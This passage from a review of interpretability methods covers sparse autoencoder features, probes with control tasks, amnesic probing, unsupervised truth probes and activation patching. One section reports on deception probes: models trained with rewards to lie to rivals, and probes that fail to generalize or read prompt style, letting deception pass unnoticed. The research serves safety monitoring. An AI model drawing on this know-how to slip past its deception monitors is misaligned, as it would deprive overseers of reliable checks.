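Their standard score used half top-activating and half random fragments of text. This could inflate an explanation's score, because very high activations are easy to tell from values near zero. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, the scores were much lower, but dictionary features still beat the alternatives. The lower scores probably understate how well the explanations work, because each test covered just 640 tokens, and a rarely active feature may never activate strongly in so little text. Random directions are also a fairly easy comparison, since they still benefit from the trained network's clusters. *Automatically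 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used a harder comparison, keeping only the most active neurons on each input, and still found dictionary features much more interpretable.

So dictionary features seem easier to describe than neurons, but a feature can fit its description well on one kind of text and badly on another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which a "refusal" feature identified from chat-formatted data failed to generalize to ordinary web text in the same model. This matters for safety monitoring because a researcher who checks the feature only on chats would not know it can fail elsewhere.

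The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the data used to train it. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on text unlike what the model has learned found features that were less robust across datasets and changed more between random seeds. It proposes training them on text the model generates itself. This made the features clearly more stable across seeds than training on instruction data, but the difference was smaller when compared with ordinary web text.

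*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) recommends almost the opposite, training each autoencoder on a single domain so that its limited dictionary captures that domain in more detail. This means accepting what Bolukbasi and colleagues call dataset-level concepts instead of features that work everywhere, which is reasonable if researchers apply the features only within the training domain.

### Better scores and their limits

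Researchers have recently scored explanations more carefully. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, discusses a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A test needs examples of "stop" in other phrases to expose the first error and examples of "stop" after "won't" to expose the second. Random text will rarely contain enough of either. EleutherAI also points out that the correlation score of Bills and colleagues favors recall, so overly broad explanations can still score well.

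*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) counts a feature as interpretable if people can tell which examples activate it, even if they cannot put the pattern into words. Doing without written explanations removes the problem of vague wording, but the result still depends on which examples people see.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ways of choosing training data across three language models. More diverse data often raised automated interpretability scores, but random sampling better preserved the original activations and the results of interventions. A researcher who looked only at the interpretability score might therefore choose the sparse autoencoder that represents the model less well.

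High scores also poorly predict what happens when researchers amplify a feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. A language model described each feature they tested and was scored on how well it predicted which new examples would activate the feature. They also scored how well amplifying features steered the model's output towards a chosen concept. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better at steering in roughly 65% of comparisons. The correlation disappeared when the researchers selected the features that changed the model's predictions most.

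## When a probe finds information, does the model use it?

A linear probe scores an activation h by multiplying each of its numbers by a weight, summing the products, and adding a constant: s = w · h + b. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, researchers usually turn the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). They label a set of activations and adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Training the probe does not change the model. The probe's accuracy is the share of new activations that it labels correctly.

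Even if a probe identifies tense correctly 95% of the time, the model might not use tense. The probe may have learned to work out tense itself from activations that only identify the words. It may be detecting something that correlates with tense in this dataset, such as the mention of a date. Or the activations may represent tense, but the later layers don't use it.

### How much can a probe learn by itself?

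A probe's accuracy on its training examples proves nothing if there are few of them. Suppose we have n activations of d numbers each, where n is no larger than d and no activation is a weighted sum of the others. We label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A probe that reproduces the labels has to satisfy n equations, w · hᵢ = yᵢ, with d unknown weights, and these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. For the activations (1, 2) and (3, 1) with the labels +1 and −1, the weights −0.6 and 0.8 work. A probe on GPT-2 Small's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, can therefore fit 768 random labels perfectly.

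Testing on new examples exposes a probe that has fit coin-toss labels, because its accuracy drops to about 50%. This test is less effective at exposing a probe that has memorized words, since most words in a test set also occur in the training set. A probe that has learned to label "the" as an article will be right about every new "the", even if the activation represents only which word it is.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorize. They gave every word a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags in their dataset and used the same tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. They then defined

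selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, it did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang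 suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorizes.

Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have done well without grammatical information, which the activations may still contain. The control task itself has also drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the task looks nothing like language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the activations contribute nothing to the control task. The activations do identify the word, which is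 most of what the task requires.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorizing thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits, so the researcher has less need to tune the probe's size.

### What else goes along with the label?

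A control can also test for one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained a control probe on the shuffled labels. This probe can still learn how often patching succeeds at each position, but not which states at that position lead to success.

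They compared the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore cannot explain these results.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) took BERT's input embeddings, the vectors that stand for each word before the first layer, and tried to predict from them lists of properties that people associate with words. The predictor scored 0.25 on one dataset, close to the method's ceiling of 0.27. When they replaced the categories in the lists with random ones, so that a dog might no longer count as an animal, the score fell only to 0.23. They conclude that the predictor is insensitive to meaning, which seems too strong.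 They had left the other properties intact, and shuffling all of them cut the score to 0.10. But the experiment does show that a high overall score is weak evidence about any one kind of property, such as categories.

### Do networks represent things they have no use for?

Even a selective probe that reads exactly the intended property may find information the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless during training. Their networks, mostly small recurrent ones, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one version only on the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. The tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They trained a comparison version on the same number of pairs from the full dataset.

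They then probed both versions for tense, using other sentences in both tenses. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when tense had been useless and 82.9% when it had varied. Guessing would give 50%. They repeated this for whether the subject was singular or plural, and for whether the object was. Across four types of network and all three properties, making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points.

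The automatic tense labels agreed with those of the probing dataset only 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data. These seem unlikely to explain such similar results. Much of the information seems to come from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in one type of network. Even then, varying the tense in the training data made little difference.

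They also built an artificial task in which the network had to determine whether two strings start with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" didn't affect the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. This is probably because information from the input persists unless training causes the network to discard it, and larger networks have more capacity to retain it.

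Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. This holds only if the probe can detect information in the form the network stores it, which the probes for black and white pieces in the Othello network could not do.

### What happens when researchers remove the information?

A more direct test is to delete the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the last layer of BERT:

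1. They trained a linear probe for the property.
2. They removed the directions that the probe reads. For a single direction w, this replaces h with h − (w · h / w · w) w.
3. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. They had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

Removing any large part of an activation can harm a model's performance, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high rate because the words were visible in the input.

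| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
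| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes find phrase boundaries far more accurately than chance, yet BERT predicts words just as well without this information. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses it in earlier layers and no longer needs it in the last layer. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so the information may have a small effect in that case.

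They also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with the effect of removal. In the table, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in correct words is about −0.09. But raw accuracy is misleading when one label is very common. 86% of the named-entity labels are the same, so that probe's 93.5% accuracy is only 7 points better than always guessing that label. Subtracting the share of the most common label from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation to 0.77, though six properties are too few to trust either figure. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they show directly that a probe can succeed on a property whose removal does no harm.

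The removal method is fairly crude. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing grammatical relations took out 738 directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. With grammatical relations, BERT got 8.7% of words right after targeted removal and 4.7% after random removal. This is unsurprising because they removed 779 directions, and that many random directions will generally span all 768 dimensions. By the original rule, these results are not evidence that BERT uses either property.

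They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label, calculated as the average activation with that label minus the average of all the others. For grammatical relations, removing 41 directions left the probe only slightly better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing random directions. They also tried LEACE, a method that provably removes all the information about a property that a linear probe could detect. Targeted removal again did more damage than random removal for all three properties.

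BERT's predictions therefore seem to depend on grammatical information, though much less than the first experiment suggested. Removing detailed parts of speech lowered accuracy by 82 points in the original study, but by only 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. The original result for phrase boundaries probably still holds, because a method that removes too much should exaggerate the damage, and removing them did none.

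### Can a probe find truth without labels?

Labeling examples is much harder for a probe meant to detect truth or deception than for one that detects a sentence's tense, which people can mostly agree on. Researchers want to know what the model represents as true, but they can only label examples according to what they themselves believe. In most datasets, the true answer is also what people usually say and what the model would output, so a probe that separates true from false could be detecting any of these.

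Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For each pair, a probe gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the first and second text are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a probe that minimizes the average of

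[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term is small only if one of the probabilities is close to 0. They also subtracted the average activation of all "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not just detect the last word.

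CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels got 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions in front of the real one had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was promising, because a probe for truth should keep working when the model's answers get worse.

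Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two conditions don't single out truth. Any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it contains the letter "z", can be written as h, which is 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if not. For a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is [h − h]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. This probe gets a perfect score although its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

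The proof shows that such probes exist, but CCS might still find truth in practice if truth is what stands out most in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when something else stands out. They asked the language model Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS did no better than chance on the reviews, while many of its probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

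In a more realistic version, the prompt stated that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. This is a serious problem for finding out what a model represents as true, because ordinary text is full of people's opinions.

CCS did achieve its original accuracy on ordinary prompts without any labels, but these results suggest that the accuracy came from how prominent the answer was in the activations, not from the logic of negation. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Emmons found that principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction of greatest variation, was 97–98% as effective as CCS on the same pairs.

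### Do deception probes detect deception?

Labels let a researcher train a probe on which answers are true, but the labels may fit two properties equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same in these conversations, so the researcher can't tell from the labels which one the probe detects. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

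Jayabahu used rewards to train the language model Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely in the test. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly (1.000) from the same activations. The first probe's low score for truth therefore didn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

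The second probe's training data also included labelled conversations with rivals and was about twice as large, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from separating the two properties. The second probe may also just be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Probes trained on allies don't always fail, either. They scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth in two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The experiment does show that a score below chance isn't enough to conclude that the truth has disappeared from the activations.

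Comparisons between prompts can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. When he trained a new ally probe for each variant, the scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. When he used one fixed probe for all 14, the scores ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, so a developer who had checked them only on honest conversations could not have told them apart.

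Other deception probes may be detecting the style of the prompt. In an experiment reported in *Rift* (2026), researchers trained a probe to recognize lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on others, such as history. All the lies came from prompts that started a role-playing game, while all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Testing on a new subject does not rule this out, because the prompts differ in the same way in every subject.

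More varied training data can fix at least some of these failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on standard data seemed to get worse as the models got larger. When Kumar added examples in different styles, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.979–0.983 on styles absent from their training data, for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model. The problem was therefore the narrow data, not model size or a basic limit of linear probes.

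Jayabahu also cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.96–0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. In another study he cites, however, the average score on unfamiliar domains fell to 0.376 after further training of the models, even though that training never rewarded them for fooling the probe. Deception probes can work well under some conditions, but a developer needs examples of deception to check them, and examples written to order may differ from the deception that a model learns by itself.

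### Can a language model describe another model's activations?

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so researchers have begun to use a language model, the describer, to answer questions in ordinary words about the activations of another model, the target. Patchscopes inserts an activation from the target into the describer while the describer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all tokens and trains the describer to answer questions about them.

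Suppose the target reads a sentence about Alice, and the describer reports that she comes from France. The target may have represented this fact, or the describer may have recovered Alice's name from the activations and answered from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods with a model that saw only the original text and the question. It used six kinds of question from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The describer was a copy of the target, so both had the same knowledge.

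| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, access to the activations brought no advantage. With Llama, however, LIT beat the text-only model on two kinds of question, including which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76%). Either the activations or LIT's extra training in answering questions could explain this.

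Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. When they gave an ordinary model only the reconstructed text, it got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for LIT. It did worse than LIT on sports (76% against 84%), but about as well or better on most of the other questions. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain most of LIT's success on these benchmarks, whether or not LIT also uses what the target has computed.

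To separate the sources, researchers need facts that one model has learned and the other has not. Li and colleagues built such a test and found that the descriptions often reflected the describer's own knowledge, including facts the target had not learned, instead of what the activations contained. A more capable describer could make this worse, because it can produce plausible answers to more questions without using the target's activations. The benchmarks that both methods had done well on would not reveal the problem, since a describer with the same knowledge as the target gives the right answer whichever source it uses.

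## How far do patching and ablation results depend on the experimenter's choices?

Patching and ablation give better evidence than probes about what a model uses, but the results also depend on how researchers change an activation and how they measure the effect. Two careful researchers can therefore patch the same model on the same task and identify different components as important.

### A patching experiment step by step

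Suppose a researcher wants to find the components that recall where landmarks are. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Choose a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.
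5. Calculate how much of the clean output this restored, then repeat for every other component.

The usual score is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the value of some metric, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A component scores 0 if patching it changes nothing and 1 if patching it fully restores the clean value. The researcher has to make several choices along the way:

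| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Corrupted input | A similar prompt, or the clean prompt with random noise added to some of its token vectors |
| Direction | Copy clean activations into the corrupted run, or corrupted activations into the clean run |
| Ablation value, if there is no second prompt | Zero, or the component's average activation |
| What to replace | A layer, an attention head or a single connection, at all token positions or only some |
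| How much at once | One layer, or a window of neighbouring layers |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability or accuracy |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

Some choices change which question the experiment answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a run on "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it stores the language of the prompt. The two experiments could highlight different components and both be right. Other choices produce errors because the result does not answer the question the researcher meant to ask.

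### Restoring and corrupting find different components

Heimersheim and Nanda use a simple example to show why the direction of patching matters. Two components, A and B, feed into a third, C, and all three are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An OR gate makes C 1 if A or B is 1, while an AND gate requires both to be 1.

| Circuit | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
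|---|---|---|
| OR gate | C becomes 1, so the researcher finds A | C stays 1, so the researcher misses A |
| AND gate | C stays 0, so the researcher misses A | C becomes 0, so the researcher finds A |

The same goes for B. Restoring a component tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Both tests are reasonable, but neither identifies every component involved.

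Restoring an activation can leave the output unchanged even when that activation holds relevant information. In an AND gate, for example, C needs the information in A but cannot use it without B. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that introduces these methods to non-experts, explains that an unchanged output means the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, which is only half true in this case.

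Researchers can find both components in either kind of gate by patching in both directions, or by patching A and B together. With the second option, the number of combinations to test grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and some behaviours may need three or more heads.

Restoring can also make one component seem to do the whole task. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the information the head copied.

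### Self-repair

A model can also start to behave like an OR gate after a researcher damages it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

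According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the other components restored about 70% of the lost effect in that study. At this rate, a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would seem to add only 0.6. A researcher who ranked heads by ablation could then place this head below one that adds 1 and has no backup. In GPT-2 Small, other heads made up for the loss of the Name Mover heads even more completely.

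In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution. They found self-repair there too, so it isn't limited to narrow tasks. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. On some prompts the later components overcorrected, which would make a helpful head look harmful.

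"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" identifies two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair, in which ablating a component changes the model's output less than expected. One is the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes logits. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Suppose a head contributes 2 of a logit difference of 5, and the stream shrinks by 10% without it. The remaining 3 becomes 3 / 0.9 ≈ 3.3, so the ablation shows a loss of 1.7 instead of 2, even though no other component has compensated for the missing head.

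In the other mechanism, a few neurons normally cancel part of the head's output. When the head is removed, they cancel less. This fits a finding by McGrath and colleagues that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of the model's most likely token.

An ablation correctly measures how much the output changes when a component is missing and the rest of the model reacts. The result misleads researchers when they treat it as the component's normal contribution. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. In mice, neurons in both brain hemispheres hold the plan for an upcoming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. They needed both experiments to learn that each side could restore the other.

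### Noise or a different prompt?

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds strong random noise to those words' vectors, a method used in influential earlier work on where models store facts.

The first test measured factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts and restoring the MLPs of five neighbouring layers at a time. When the prompts were corrupted with noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which suggests that the model recalls facts there. When words were replaced instead, that peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced words across different numbers of layers restored at once.

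They also tested a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. When they used probability as the measure, replacement identified three heads and noise identified seven, with only two in common. Earlier studies with more elaborate methods had also found all three heads that replacement identified.

A likely reason is that noise puts the model into states that never arise from real text. On ordinary sentences about Mary and John, the Name Mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads gave the two names similar shares of their attention, 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads, which reduce the Name Movers' attention to the wrong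 name, then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after the swap. So the noise seems to have disrupted other parts of the mechanism as well as removing the information.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peaks. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the peaks from replacement were up to four times sharper. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, because it at least keeps the inputs similar to those the model was trained on.

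The choice of which words to replace mostly determines what the experiment tests. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", they detected some of the S-Inhibition heads but at most one of the three Name Movers. When they replaced the first two names with random ones and measured logit difference, they identified all three Name Movers but none of the S-Inhibition heads. The first experiment traces information about which name is repeated and the second traces information about what the names are, so it would be a mistake to run only one and report the heads it detects as the circuit.

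### One layer or several?

Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. When they used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak.

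The layers may work together like an AND gate, so that restoring any one of them has little effect. Restoring a whole window of layers also stops corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the result applies to the window as a group, so it is a mistake to plot it at the middle layer and conclude that this layer is responsible for the effect.

### Logit difference or probability?

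Two metrics can rank the same components differently. Suppose a model has only three possible answers, and a researcher restores either component A or component B in the corrupted run, with these invented logits:

| Run | Paris | Rome | London | Paris minus Rome | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 86.7% |
| Corrupted | 2 | 6 | 4 | −4 | 1.6% |
| A restored | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 10.7% |
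| B restored | 5 | 6 | 4 | −1 | 24.5% |

By logit difference, A recovers (0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 50% and B recovers 37.5%, so A seems more important. By probability, A recovers only 11% and B recovers 27%, so B seems more important. The metrics disagree because A lowers the logit of "Rome" without changing that of "Paris", while B raises the logit of "Paris" but leaves it slightly below that of "Rome".

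Both metrics are correct, but logit difference measures the model's preference between two chosen answers, while probability measures how likely it is to give one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust logit difference most, because components add to logits fairly directly. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But they warn that a patch that merely damages the model will tend to lower the wrong answer's logit, since the corrupted model strongly favours that answer, and this can raise the logit difference. Patching component A could have had this effect, so a researcher should check the two logits separately before concluding that A helps recall Paris.

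This happens in real models too. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring MLPs at the last token of a landmark's name with the effect at its middle tokens. When they used noise as the corruption, the effect at the last token was 1.74 times as large measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as large measured by logit difference, so which position seemed more important depended on the metric.

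Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two Negative Name Mover heads, which lower the right name's logit. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Their threshold for detecting a head was a drop of about 0.027. One of the negative heads lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it using probability, though they detected it using logit difference. Missing it was an error because the researchers wanted to find every head that matters.

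### How faithful is a circuit?

Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside the circuit for Mary and John and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed details of that test and got scores from below 0% to above 100%.

The original researchers described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%. This is worrying because their version of the test fits the original claim best. Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at positions outside the circuit.

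A circuit's score can also depend on whether the researcher averages over prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.5. Both average 2.05, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. But if the researcher calculates a percentage for each prompt first, the scores are 90% and 500%, and their average is 295%.

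Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent and concluded that the circuit fails on many examples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. In their experiments on GPT-2 Small and another small model, the worst scores came from prompts on which the full model showed little effect. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This explains the outliers well, but it may not explain all of the variation, because the middle half of the scores in Miller and colleagues' tests also spread over as much as 50 percentage points.

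A score near 100% can also be misleading. Suppose some heads add 6 to the logit difference and others subtract 2.4, for a total of 3.6. A circuit with only 60% of the positive effect and none of the negative heads also produces 3.6, so it gets a perfect score although it leaves out much of the mechanism. Some published circuits score far above or below 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 348% and 7% for two circuits that process ambiguous sentences.

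### What counts as part of the task?

Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carries, while replacing it with an average over similar prompts, or with its value from one of them, removes only the information that varies between those prompts. Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit depends on this choice, using a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program instead of training. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses each token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection that carries this information belongs to the circuit if the researcher tests it by setting it to zero, because the model then fails, but not if the researcher replaces it with its value from another input, because nothing changes.

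An earlier study had tested three automatic methods on such models and reported that they failed to recover the full circuit. The methods ablated by substituting values from other inputs, but the study's answer key was based on ablation to zero. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once the answer key matched their type of ablation and two of the methods were adapted to test single connections, as the third already did.

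Either ablation value can be right here, depending on the question. In the Mary and John example, a researcher should use zero to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and averages to study only how it chooses between the names. In ordinary networks, zero has a further disadvantage because it can push the model's activations far outside their usual range.

### How stable are automatically discovered circuits?

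GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections of the kind these methods test, and patching them one at a time is slow, so automatic methods estimate the effect of each patch. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the slope of the metric, meaning how quickly the metric changes with the activation. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Researchers then average the estimates over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages.

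Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits vary. They made 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table shows the average overlap and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differed from the full model's.

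| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
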